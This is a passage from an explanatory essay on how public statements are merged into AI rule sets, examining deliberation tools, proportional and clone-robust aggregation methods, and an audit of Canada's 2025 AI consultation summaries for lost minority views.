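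The predictions in step 3 can also disadvantage minorities. If the reward model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, the statement that person would have ranked first may never reach the final four. Tessler and colleagues warn that this could happen more often to people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write in standard English. Small and colleagues found that a language model's predictions of Polis votes were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90 per cent confidence were right about 90 per cent of the time. But they expected the predictions to be worse for people whose combination of views doesn't fit a familiar political type.

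More than 5,700 people took part in the DeepMind study. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports its main result, that over 56 per cent of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. This is a modest lead, but the system took seconds to do what took the mediators several minutes. When the developers removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that the simulated election was the main reason people endorsed its statements.

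### What a critique round changes

Contributors to the 2023 public constitution had no chance to object to the merged sentences before training. In the Habermas Machine, all contributors read the combined statement and can say what it leaves out, and the model must write a new version in response. The last two steps test whether the group prefers the new version.

Suppose that in a group of five, three people want care with medical advice, one wants no advice at all, and one wants advice for people who cannot see a doctor. The first winning statement is probably "be careful with medical advice". The fifth person writes a critique saying that their nearest clinic is a day's drive away, and a revised draft adds an exception for people in that position. If two of the three in the majority are happy to include it, perhaps because they had never thought about such cases, the new version beats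 the old one by three to two. The person who wants no advice can also write a critique, but a draft that bans medical advice would still lose by four to one. Critiques are therefore most useful to a minority whose condition the others can accept.

The measurements fit this picture fairly well. As the previous section described, minority opinions had proportional weight in the first statements and greater than proportional weight after the critiques, while people's own opinions moved the other way. Sharoff (2026) notes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that the revised statements included the minority's critiques but that support tended to grow more for majority positions.

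These two findings are compatible, since one concerns the text and the other the people who read it. Dissenters may have found the majority's reasons convincing, or they may have given way once the statement acknowledged their dissent. In surveys afterwards, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure. Tessler and colleagues also found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in belief. For a rule set, the text matters more, because the developer trains the model on it. But if the developer holds another vote after the discussion, fewer people may be left to defend the exception.

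A critique only helps if someone acts on it. The Christian participant in the interviews by Klingefjord and colleagues had in effect offered a critique, but the card stayed the same.

It is unclear whether the method would work for a thousand contributors. Tessler and colleagues worry that simply adding people would produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest, but haven't tested, splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements ten at a time, and then combining those ten results.

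The odds are poor for a small minority. If 50 of the 1,000 people want the same exception and sit at random tables, about 60 tables will have none of them, 31 or 32 will have one, and eight or nine will have two or more. If one person's critique is enough to add the exception to a table's statement, about 40 statements will include it, and it will reach every or nearly every group of ten tables in the next round. If it takes two people, only eight or nine statements will include it, and it won't reach some groups. Even in the better case, only a minority of the statements in the next round will include the exception, so its supporters would need another chance to object.

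A developer could save time by having language models play the participants and write the critiques. The title of a September 2026 study, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gives a reason not to. The study's main tests covered 100 groups. The effect may not be the same size for questions of values, but a simulated group that agrees too easily would be least useful for finding objections. Small and colleagues reject replacing participants with simulations on ethical grounds as well.

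### Whether agreement is the right goal

Weinberg (2026) writes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that tools such as Polis, Talk to the City and those behind the state programme Engaged California can organise thousands of contributions into themes while "preserving minority positions that would otherwise be submerged". The article offers no measurements to support this. Weinberg also warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon viewpoints. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a program might file them under "community impact" or drop them.

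Both statements can be true, depending on what counts as preserving a position. Polis keeps rejected comments in its data export, and Talk to the City can list a rare claim far down in a report, so in that sense the position survives. But it may not reach anyone who makes a decision, and on that point the evidence favours Weinberg's warning. Polis's routing formula can leave a rare statement almost unseen, and the models in the DeliberationBank tests represented minority opinions less well than others. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether such tools protect uncommon contributions about as well as human summarisers do, and would bar tools that fail from public use. That standard seems sensible, and it would replace a general claim about these tools with a result for each one.

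Wichers raises a more basic objection in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. The developers of the Habermas Machine built it to bring people together and then counted it a success when they did. Wichers thinks this assumes that agreement is the purpose of democracy. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Wichers argues that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. Democratic institutions manage such conflicts by letting the losing side keep its standing and try again, whereas the Habermas Machine has to return a single statement.

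Other critics agree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Wichers quotes Palomo Hernández, who finds "a very narrow conception of deliberative democracy" in the design. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the results statistically sound but questions what they mean for democracy. These objections concern the system's goal, so they would stand even if another team replicated the results. The developers themselves obtained similar results when they repeated the experiment with a demographically representative UK sample.

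Wichers is right about the design, because no step lets a group report that it could not agree, and the researchers chose the questions, screening out ones that might provoke offensive comments. But, at least for the wording of the statements, the measurements after the critique round are evidence against Wichers's prediction that a system built for consensus will systematically give dissent too little weight. The developers also didn't rely on agreement alone, since participants judged the statements for clarity, informativeness and fairness.

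The objection has more force for AI rule sets than for most public consultations. Wichers accepts tools that gather opinions and leave the decision to politicians, whom voters can remove. A merged rule is used in training, where the feedback model applies it thousands of times without anyone reconsidering it. If one person in five still opposes a rule after a critique round, the developer has a reason to record their objection beside it, even though the Habermas Machine would return only the winning statement.

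## Ways of merging that keep minority positions

A critique round works only while contributors are available to object. Many developers have only a file of statements and perhaps some votes, so they need other ways to keep rare views from disappearing.

### Sharing one weight among near-copies

Much of the case for merging concerns weight, since forty paraphrases of one idea have forty chances in a random draw. A developer can keep all forty and remove that advantage by dividing the weight of a single statement among them.

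Independence of clones, which Tideman introduced in 1987, is the same idea applied to elections. It requires that adding a near-copy of a candidate not change who wins. The Habermas Machine's voting rule has this property. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the standard method of training a chatbot on human comparisons lacks it. That method ranks answers by how often each one beats a rival, averaged over all its rivals.

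Suppose people compare three answers to the paracetamol question in pairs. The standard dose beats general caution 60 to 40 and a refusal 55 to 45, and caution beats a refusal 70 to 30. The dose averages 57.5 per cent and caution 55, so the dose ranks first. If someone adds a second refusal that means the same as the first, the dose averages 56.7 per cent and caution 60, so caution ranks first although nobody has changed their mind.

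Procaccia and colleagues corrected this by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other. They tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared about food, art or romance. When they added near-copies, the top-ranked topic under standard training changed from romance to art, while the weighted version's results hardly changed. They chose this case to illustrate the problem, and they say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

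One flaw in these weights is that a near-copy of a statement can take most of the original's weight. In one illustration, an answer in the corner of a square has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy is added slightly further in, the pair's combined weight is 0.42, close to the earlier figure, but the near-copy gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) therefore require near-identical items to have near-identical weights. Otherwise a campaigner could take over a minority's weight by submitting a slightly altered version of its statement.

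Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a method that meets this requirement for any measure of distance. Its simplest form works as follows:

1. Pick a radius and link every two statements that are no further apart than that.
2. Treat two statements as equivalent if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other statements.
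3. Give each set of equivalent statements the same share, and divide it equally among the members.
4. Repeat for every radius from zero up to a chosen maximum, and average the results.

(Cosine distance will not do here, because the method needs a distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In the earlier example, "be careful" is 0.2 from each of the other two statements about medical advice, but those two are 0.72 apart. The angle between embeddings does work. It is about 37 degrees for the close pairs and 74 for the distant one.)

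The second step deals with the chaining problem. At a radius of 50 degrees, "be careful" is linked to both other statements, so a program that grouped everything connected would group all three. But "never" is not linked to the statement about people who cannot see a doctor, so no two of the three wordings have the same set of links. Each wording keeps its own share at every radius below 74 degrees.

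| Statement | Contributors | Share of draws if nobody merges | After merging into "be careful" | With shared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Be careful with medical advice" | 60 | 60% | 100% | 33% |
| "Never give medical advice" | 25 | 25% | 0% | 33% |
| "Give medical advice to people who cannot see a doctor" | 15 | 15% | 0% | 33% |

Real paraphrases are not identical, so the 60 would get somewhat more than a third. Every statement also keeps some weight, however bad the embeddings are. If an embedding model places a statement next to its opposite, the two share weight, but neither is removed.

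The drawback is that 60 people now have no more influence than 15, which Berriaud and colleagues accept. In their small synthetic test, an attacker added 20 variants of one post to a feed of 26. Without weighting, these variants took up nearly half of the feed. The weights cut their share to about that of a few independent posts, but also reduced the share of six similar posts from genuine, independent users, because distance alone cannot distinguish a campaign from real agreement. A developer who has votes on the statements could multiply each statement's weight by its support, which would restore some of the evidence that repetition provides.

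Neither team applied its weights to rules for an AI. Weighting also leaves a thousand statements on the list, so it balances the training but doesn't help readers who want a short list.

### Giving every large enough group a claim

If the list must be short, the developer has to decide whose rules go on it. One option is to allocate places the way proportional elections allocate seats. With 100 people and ten places, any ten people who agree on a rule can put it on the list.

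Choosing the ten most popular rules gives no such guarantee. Suppose ten of the 100 contributors have been in prison and approve only of a rule about parole officers. The other 90 all approve of the same twelve general rules. The ten chosen rules would then all be general ones, and the ten contributors who have been in prison would get no rule they approve of.

A rule set that leaves out a large enough minority can fail a test called justified representation. Suppose *n* people are choosing *k* rules. The test requires that, in any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same rule, at least one person approves a rule in the chosen set. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Halpern and colleagues applied this kind of test to platforms such as Polis, treating statements as candidates and "agree" votes as approvals. The main difficulty was that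 each participant votes on only some of the statements, so the votes may not show that a group shares a favourite.

For AI rules the basic test is too easy to pass. Real former prisoners would also approve of "be honest". Once that rule is on the list, each of them has something they approve of, and they have no further claim. Fish and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter version, balanced justified representation, which uses ratings instead of yes-or-no approvals. It matches every person to one rule, with about *n*/*k* people per rule. The set fails if there is a group *S* of at least *n*/*k* people, a rule *a* and a rating *t* such that, for everyone in *S*,

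rating of *a* ≥ *t* > rating of the person's matched rule

If all ten former prisoners rate the parole rule 5 and would otherwise be matched to "be honest", which they rate 4, the set fails and the parole rule has a claim to inclusion. It loses that claim if even one of the ten rates their matched rule 5.

Bell and colleagues used a similar idea, proportionally fair clustering, on some of the statements for Grounded Constitutional AI. It chooses *k* centres among the embeddings so that no group of *n*/*k* statements would all be closer to an unchosen centre than to their nearest chosen one. This protects people only as well as the embeddings reflect what they want, so a group that opposes medical advice may count as well served by a centre that favours it. The guarantee also covers only the clustering step. Bell and colleagues later ranked the clusters by tightness and kept five, and that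 ranking did nothing to preserve proportionality.

### Writing statements for groups that have a claim

A group may agree even if no member has written a statement that suits them all. Fish and colleagues had a language model draft the statements and predict each person's rating from what they wrote. To choose *k* statements for *n* people, their process finds the statement that some group of *n*/*k* people would rate most highly, adds it to the list, sets those people aside and repeats with the rest. A majority can't fill the whole list, because its members are set aside as they receive statements.

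In their trial, 100 US residents gave their views on abortion policy, and the process produced five statements, so any 20 people who agreed had a claim to one of them. A new sample of 100 people then each rated the statement matched to them. Eighty-four said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below the midpoint of the scale. This is a strong result, especially since the raters had not supplied the original opinions. The breakdown of ratings also shows how the worst-served people felt, which an average would have hidden.

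The result may not carry over to rule sets. Each of the five statements expressed a whole position on abortion, and two of them could contradict each other without causing problems. A rule covers one aspect of behaviour and has to work alongside the others. Fish and colleagues considered letting each statement cover only part of a person's view, but rejected the idea because it would produce vague, inoffensive statements. Each rule in a public constitution does cover only part of a person's view, and several of these rules are vague and inoffensive.

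Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a successor also called *Generative Social Choice*, replaced the fixed number of statements with a word budget. Each group controls a share of the budget equal to its share of the people. With 100 people and 200 words, each person controls two words. Three people are enough to include "be careful with medical advice", but the 19-word version with the exception for people who cannot see a doctor takes ten. This makes conditions harder to include, and minority positions often depend on them.

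They also worked out how far the guarantee weakens when the language model makes mistakes. If its predicted ratings can be off by a certain amount, a group needs to be larger, or worse served, before the guarantee covers it. This is more realistic than assuming perfect predictions. But the guarantee depends on the model's worst error, and a model is likely to make its worst errors about people with unusual views. On four sets of texts from drug reviews and a Polis conversation about improving a city, their program beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality. The satisfaction scores apparently came from a language model, not from the people who wrote the texts.

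In one of their examples, nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite. A list with one short statement for each view passes the basic test, but a reader would think opinion was evenly split. The balanced version gives the nine people nine-tenths of the words. This is clearly a better description of public opinion, but it suits a rule set less well, because random draws would train the chatbot towards the minority's position in a tenth of the comparisons.

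The length of the list determines how large a minority must be to have a claim to a rule. With 1,000 contributors, a ten-rule constitution protects groups of at least 100, and a 75-rule constitution protects groups of at least 14. If only two contributors raise the problem with parole officers, the constitution would need 500 rules to give them a claim. Very small groups need someone to read their statements and judge them on their merits.

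### Counting before summarising

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources. In the *REFER* study, Huang, Fayek and Zhang told the model to work out how many of the texts expressed each of two named views before writing a balanced summary. They took the idea from research on human judgement showing that people reason better about frequencies such as "20 out of 100" than about probabilities.

They tested five models on 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. In a third of the sets the two sides were equal in size, and in the rest they split 75 to 25. One of their measures is how unevenly a summary underrepresents the two sides. When the prompt also told the model to think step by step, counting usually improved this measure by 5 to 9 per cent on the uneven review sets for the four larger models, and by 2 to 7 per cent on the uneven tweet sets for all five.

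Counting did not help by itself. Without an added instruction, such as to think step by step or "be fair", the same measure got slightly worse in 19 of 20 comparisons on uneven inputs and did not change in the other. Counting scored better on a measure based on classifying each sentence, so the results are mixed. Llama 3-8B, the smallest model, did worse on the uneven reviews even with step-by-step thinking. In a published example, it skipped the count and began with "mixed reviews", while a larger Llama model began by reporting four positive and four negative reviews. Current models follow instructions far better, so this failure is probably rare now.

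The fairest summaries came from prompts that supplied the true counts. Huang, Fayek and Zhang treat this as an upper limit, since most users don't have those counts. A project that has held a vote has them, so its developers should put them in the prompt instead of having the model estimate them.

Other limits are harder to work around. The smallest minority in the tests was a quarter of the texts, so the results are weak evidence about a minority of 15 people in 100 and no evidence about one of two in 1,000. The prompt also has to name the views in advance. A model that counts statements for and against medical advice will count the 15 people who mention doctors as "for" and leave out the condition they attached.

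### Deciding first and writing second

Aghaebe and colleagues used a formal rule instead of a language model to combine critics' opinions in the film-review study, which covered 914 films with about 94 reviews each. A model first recorded whether each critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot, pacing and performances. After the rule had combined these verdicts, a language model only put the result into words.

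The rule comes from belief merging, a branch of logic concerned with combining sources that contradict one another. With seven aspects and two possible verdicts on each, there are 128 possible overall verdicts. For each of them, the program adds up how far it is from every critic's own verdicts:

*D*(*w*) = Σ (over critics *c*) Σ (over aspects *j*) |*w*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ|

It then picks the overall verdict *w* with the smallest total. If several tie, it averages them.

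Another language model scored the summaries out of ten on several qualities. One of these was how clearly a summary showed that critics disagreed.

| Model | Score for showing disagreement when the model combined the reviews | Score when the formal rule combined them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 6.4 | 6.7 |
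| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

The formal rule improved the output of the Llama models, which had sometimes produced computer code instead of a summary. It made little difference to the Qwen models' output and made GPT-5's worse.

A likely reason is that the rule, as Aghaebe and colleagues used it, is majority voting, although they present it as an alternative to "collapsing disagreement through majority voting". The formula is a sum, so the program can choose the verdict on each aspect separately. Suppose 60 critics like the pacing and 34 dislike it. A positive verdict on pacing adds 34 to the total and a negative one adds 60, so the program chooses the positive verdict, whatever its verdicts on the other six aspects. The 34 critics' view does not appear in the result, because only an exact tie produces a "mixed" verdict. If critics give graded scores, the side whose scores add up to more wins.

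GPT-5 could report the 34 critics when it read the reviews itself, but not when it received only the majority's verdict. The other scores are harder to explain. The published summaries mostly contrast one aspect with another, such as strong performances with a weak plot, and the judging model may have credited them for that. When the researchers read the summaries of 50 films themselves, they found fewer minority views suppressed, particularly with the Llama models. Much of that improvement probably came from covering more aspects.

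The general theory allows constraints, which would stop the rule from settling each issue separately. A developer could specify, for instance, that an AI which refuses all medical questions can't also give doses to people far from a clinic. The program would then choose the permitted combination with the smallest total distance. This prevents contradictions, but the result still depends on how many people hold each position.

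Changing how the program combines the distances would do more for minorities. Suppose 85 people answer yes to four disputed questions and 15 answer no to all four. Minimising the total distance gives four yeses. If the program instead minimises the largest distance to any one person, it chooses two yeses and two noes, so everyone loses on two questions. But a single person who answered no to everything would have the same effect as the 15, which is far too much power for one contributor.

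Separating the decision from the writing still helps with rule sets, because the developer can publish the questions, the counts and the result for anyone to check before a model writes the rules. Even majority voting can then preserve a minority's condition if the condition has its own question. Of the 100 people in the medical example, 75 want at least some advice. If 40 of the 60 careful people would accept an exception for those who cannot see a doctor, the exception passes by 55 to 45. If nobody lists that question, the exception cannot pass. Aghaebe and colleagues drew up a fixed list of common aspects, and such a list will usually miss a rare condition. A developer would do better to search the statements for words such as "unless", "except" and "only if", and turn each condition into a question.

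### Keeping the disagreement in the rules

The 25 people who want no medical advice lose under any of these procedures if the final rule has to cover every case. The developer can instead write a conditional rule, publish the dissent, or offer more than one default.

A conditional rule works when the two sides are thinking of different cases. Asking each side when it would accept the other's answer can show whether they are. In the example of the care worker with a cough who can't afford to miss a shift, people who put the common good first may be picturing frail residents, while people who put autonomy first may be picturing an office. A rule could then tell the chatbot to urge users to stay at home if they look after people who could become seriously ill, and otherwise to explain the risks and let them choose. Both sides should vote on that wording, since neither proposed it.

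Such rules are longer, and someone has to check that they don't conflict. The feedback model also has to judge whether the condition holds, often with only the user's word as evidence, and anyone can claim to live a day's drive from a clinic. A false claim hardly matters if the user is asking about a standard dose of paracetamol, because the dose is printed on the packet. The exception may not be worth having if a false claim could lead to serious harm.

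Sometimes no condition would satisfy both sides. For example, "Never give medical advice" contradicts any rule that allows some. In these cases, the developer can publish a dissent list beside the rules, much as courts publish the opinions of outvoted judges. Each entry would give the original wording, how many people supported it, the rule that prevailed and the reason. The entry for the 25 might record that they wanted no medical advice, 75 others wanted some, and the developer followed the 75.

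A dissent list does not change what the chatbot does, so it is a poor substitute for an exception that most people would accept. But it takes almost no effort, and it keeps the outvoted view on record for the next consultation. Fish and colleagues' method is better suited to making dissent lists than to training, because Boehmer and colleagues explicitly allow the statements on their lists to conflict, and each statement represents a known share of the people.

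Offering several defaults makes sense when a choice mainly affects the person who makes it. The Christian participant who wanted encouragement in the faith "only with fellow Christians" was in effect asking for a setting. A developer could let users choose how the chatbot talks about religion, just as they choose a language. As with OpenAI's defaults, this would not help the target of a harassing message or users who never open the settings. Guessing a user's preference from signs of their religion or background would be worse, because it would treat people as typical members of a group when the aim is to notice those who aren't.

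### Does this let in harmful or incoherent rules?

One objection is that some minority positions should not become rules. Ten contributors in a hundred might want an AI that helps them insult immigrants. The definition of justified representation doesn't depend on the content of a statement, so those ten would have as good a claim to a rule as the former prisoners. Clone-robust weights don't exclude such statements either, since they give every statement some share of the draws.

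The objection is mathematically correct, and a developer should not use either method without limits on content. The developer should set the limits before anyone submits a statement and apply them to popular statements as well as rare ones. A ban on rules that target people for abuse would block the rule the ten contributors wanted, and would still block it if 60 people wanted it. Staff might stretch the limits to cover positions they merely find odd or inconvenient. A public list of what they removed and why would make this easier to notice, though they may need to describe the worst statements instead of reprinting them.

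Proportional methods also don't protect every minority. With 100 people and ten rules, a claim to a rule needs ten people, and each person counts towards only one claim, so there can be at most ten claims. An organised group of ten can secure one rule, however many versions of it they submit.

Incoherence is a more serious problem for weighting and proportional lists than for some other remedies. Weighting keeps contradictory statements in the draw, and a proportional list can contain both a rule and its opposite. If a developer trains on either without further work, the preference model learns a blend of the conflicting positions. Someone therefore has to settle each conflict before training, with a condition, a choice of defaults or a vote. Positions that lose a vote should be moved from the training set to the dissent list.

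## Checking a rule set for lost positions

Merging statements can accidentally remove a position, so a developer should compare the finished rules with the statements people sent in. The fullest audit of this kind examined a summary rather than a rule set, the Canadian government's 2026 summary of what the public had told it about AI.

### The audit of Canada's consultation

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public 26 questions to help it write a new AI strategy, and received more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 people and organisations. The department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), released the answers and also summarised them on each of eight topics in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) used the released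 answers to check two of these summaries, each six sentences long, on education and skills and on safe AI and public trust.

Mahajan joined each respondent's answers on a topic into one text, then removed French, off-topic and duplicate responses and any shorter than five words. That left 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust. (A reply such as "Ban AI now" therefore never entered the audit.)

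Each response gets a coverage score, which is its cosine similarity to the nearest sentence of the summary:

*c*(*i*) = max over *j* of cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of response *i*, and *s*ⱼ is the embedding of sentence *j*. If a response has similarities of 0.31, 0.55, 0.42, 0.38, 0.29 and 0.47 to the six sentences, it scores 0.55, the largest of them. Using only the nearest sentence makes sense because a summary needs to state a view only once.

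Average coverage was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. To find out whether these scores were low, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. The random sets averaged 0.565 and 0.579, so the official summaries scored 9.1 and 8.0 per cent lower.

This comparison puts the official summaries at a disadvantage. The random responses came from people answering the same questions in much the same style, and embeddings pick up style as well as content. A whole response can also cover more subjects than a single sentence. A fairer test would have a language model rewrite the random responses as six sentences of official prose before scoring them. The random sets also varied enough that the official scores are only about two standard deviations below the random average. If the random scores follow a bell curve, roughly one random set in 50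 or 60 would score as low. Mahajan reports a probability below one in 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with that spread.

A respondent counts as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the mean:

*c*(*i*) < mean − standard deviation

The education summary excluded 421 people (16.9 per cent) by this rule, and the trust summary excluded 422 (15.3 per cent). These totals are almost useless for judging the quality of the summaries, because about 16 per cent of any bell-shaped set of scores falls below the cut-off. If ISED had written a better summary that raised everyone's score by 0.1, the mean would also have risen by 0.1, and the same people would still count as excluded. A developer who wants to track improvement between drafts needs a fixed cut-off. One way to set it is to have people read responses with a range of scores and mark where the summary stops covering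 them.

### Did the summaries filter out dissent?

The exclusion rule is more useful for comparing groups. Mahajan uses it this way to make the study's main claim, that the summaries mostly excluded people who were critical of AI. A program sorted the responses about education into nine clusters and those about trust into seven. GPT-4o-mini then read the ten responses nearest each cluster's centre and named the cluster.

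| Cluster | Topic | People | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
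| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

The two highest exclusion rates are for critics, but two sceptical clusters were covered almost completely. One of them contains 415 people who are sceptical about whether AI can be trusted. The rates for the other trust clusters account for all but about ten of the 422 excluded people, so at most 2.4 per cent of these sceptics were excluded.

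Half of the people in the transparency and regulation cluster counted as excluded, even though the trust summary opens with their general view, that public trust "hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance". Length may partly explain their low scores, since the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than others after Mahajan adjusted for features such as forceful wording. But this cluster's average was 0.12 below the overall mean, so something else must matter too, perhaps a more specific subject that the cluster's name doesn't show.

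Across all the clusters with critical names, including the two that were well covered, about 34 per cent of critics were excluded on education and 30 per cent on trust, compared with about 8 per cent of everyone else on each topic. Critics were roughly four times as likely to score low, but criticism alone doesn't explain the difference. My best guess is that vocabulary does. A sceptic who writes about AI in classrooms uses the same words as the summary, while someone who writes about corporate power does not.

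The score also can't show whether a person's stance survived. The trust summary ends by reporting "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demands for strict regulation. Someone who wants no generative AI at all may score well against that sentence, although they never asked for regulated AI. In the earlier invented embeddings, "give medical advice" was closer to "do not give medical advice" than to its own paraphrase, so an audit of that rule could flag a supporter as unrepresented and pass an opponent.

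Mahajan treats low coverage as a necessary sign of exclusion but not as proof of it. For example, a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement" lowers the score without leaving the person out. But the medical example suggests that low coverage isn't necessary either, since a position can be lost and still score very high.

Another of Mahajan's checks found a change that coverage can't explain. The education summary says respondents emphasised critical thinking "over narrow technical training". According to GPT-4o-mini's comparison, the nearest responses called for replacing AI-focused training with critical thinking and the humanities. A reader comparing the two texts could quickly spot the difference.

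Another check, Mahajan's comparison of key phrases, is less convincing. Only 13 per cent of the key phrases extracted from the responses appeared in the summaries for education, and 18 per cent for trust. Mahajan argues that this is inconsistent with compressing the responses in good faith. But the program took 30 phrases from each summary and more than 2,200 from the responses, and almost any six-sentence text would leave out most of the phrases in the responses.

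The choice of embedding model also affects which individuals are listed as excluded. When Mahajan repeated the audit with two other models, their results matched the first model's for 86 to 91 per cent of people. But only about 16 per cent of people are on the list, so changing the model would replace roughly three or four in every ten names. The same clusters had the worst coverage each time. A developer can therefore use coverage to decide which groups of statements to reread, but shouldn't use it to tell a particular contributor that the rules left them out.

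### Where the views could have been lost

Mahajan attributes the gaps to a structural property of summarising with language models, but the audit can't establish that because ISED's process also involved people. Four language models, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku, sorted the responses into themes, and human reviewers checked and refined the results. ISED then used the output in its report, "with elements paraphrased or taken directly", as quoted in BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. Officials drafting a strategy for AI might well have given little space to people who wanted no AI, even if they had used no software. Someone would have to compare the summaries with ones people wrote without models to separate the two explanations. The models may still have contributed to the gaps, since Zhu and colleagues found that models under-represent minority opinions when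 they do all the summarising.

More was lost after the stage that Mahajan checked. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, the web page that introduces the report, cuts the trust summary to three bullet points on transparency and oversight, the main risks, and compliance and public education. It leaves out the strong scepticism. However, the full report has a separate section on overall considerations that describes respondents as divided between optimism and scepticism, and the six-sentence comparison does not take this section into account. An audit should cover whichever version the decision-makers read, which for an AI is the final wording used in training.

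The official report also gives no figures for how many people held each view. In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit tried to estimate them by counting keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and words about harms in 34.6 per cent. The method is crude because a person who writes "ethical concerns are overblown" counts as mentioning harm. Still, the results suggest a near-even balance that readers could not have learned from the summaries. BetaKit and Mahajan could check the summaries only because ISED published the raw answers.

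### Keeping a record of every merge

A developer can make this kind of check much easier by keeping a provenance record, a table that traces each final rule back to the statements it came from. For the earlier medical example it might look like this:

| Original statement | People | Final rule | What the rule leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Be careful with medical advice" | 60 | "Be careful with medical advice" | Nothing |
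| "Never give medical advice" | 25 | Same | The ban |
| "Give medical advice to people who cannot see a doctor" | 15 | Same | The permission and its condition |

The merge table from the 2023 public constitution is a partial record of this kind. It omits the statements that moderators had already removed, and it has no counts.

To find lost positions, readers need to trace statements to rules as well as rules to statements. VoicesView, a tool described in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), summarises residents' comments and links every claim in a summary to the comment that supports it. These links help readers catch claims that the model made up, but not find comments that support no claim. A rule set in which every rule has a source can still leave out 40 people in 100, so the record needs a row for every statement, including the rejected ones.

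Filling in the last column takes judgement. For a long list, a developer could have a language model propose the entries, then have people read the statements with the lowest coverage and any that contain a negation or a condition.

### Asking the authors

The people who wrote the statements are the best judges of whether a merged rule still expresses their view, and many would probably welcome the chance to check. In interviews for *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of AI tools for collecting public views, participants saw that AI was useful for handling many contributions, but one feared that it might "change my words" and another wanted to check its output against the transcripts.

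Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about merged values cards without showing them their own cards alongside. A developer should show each participant both their original statement and the merged rule, then ask whether an AI that followed the rule would do what they wanted and, if not, what is missing. The developer should total the answers separately for each original statement, so that a high average can't hide a small group's objections.

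Some authors will defend their own wording even when the merged rule means the same thing. Those who reply may care more than those who don't, and a rare statement may have only one or two authors, who might not answer at all.

### Voting on the merged wording

A new vote brings in everyone who supported a statement, including those who didn't write it. The result has to be broken down by how people voted on the original statements.

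Suppose 1,000 people have voted on two statements. One is "The AI should be respectful about religion". The other, which 200 of them supported, is "The AI should not bring up religion unless the user does". A language model merges the two statements into "The AI should talk about religion respectfully", and all 1,000 people vote on the merged statement.

| Voters | Number | Agree with the merged rule | Share |
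| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported the absorbed statement | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 650 | 81% |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 | 68% |

The merged rule would pass a two-thirds requirement, yet 85 per cent of the people whose statement it absorbed don't support it. They can see that it would allow answers their statement prohibits. For example, if a user whose mother has just died asks how to get through the funeral, the merged rule would allow an answer that gently recommends prayer, because that answer is respectful.

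The developer could now put a third wording to the vote: "If the user brings up religion, the AI should talk about it respectfully." Suppose 170 of the 200 accept it. If 600 of the other 800 also accept it, it has 77 per cent support and beats the merged rule both overall and among the 200, so the first merge dropped the condition needlessly. If only 400 of the 800 accept it, support falls to 57 per cent. Many people then want the AI to be free to raise religion, and rewording the rule won't resolve that disagreement. The developer has to choose openly between the two positions or let users decide for themselves whether the AI may raise religion.

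Real voting records have more gaps than this. In the 2023 exercise, the average statement had 139 votes, so a statement with 20 per cent support would have had about 28 known supporters. If four of those 28 agreed with the merged rule, the true share of supporters who agree could plausibly be from 4 to 33 per cent. That range is wide but far below 68 per cent, so votes from even a small group can reveal a bad merge when the gap is large. With only five or six supporters, the developer would do better to talk to them.

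### Repeating the merge with other settings

Huang and colleagues suggest that future projects test how much their results depend on the choice of method. A program can easily repeat a merge with different similarity thresholds, embedding models and prompts. The developer then counts how often each pair of statements ends up together. If "never give medical advice" joins "be careful with medical advice" in 11 of 20 runs, the merge depends on an arbitrary setting, and a person should decide whether to combine the two.

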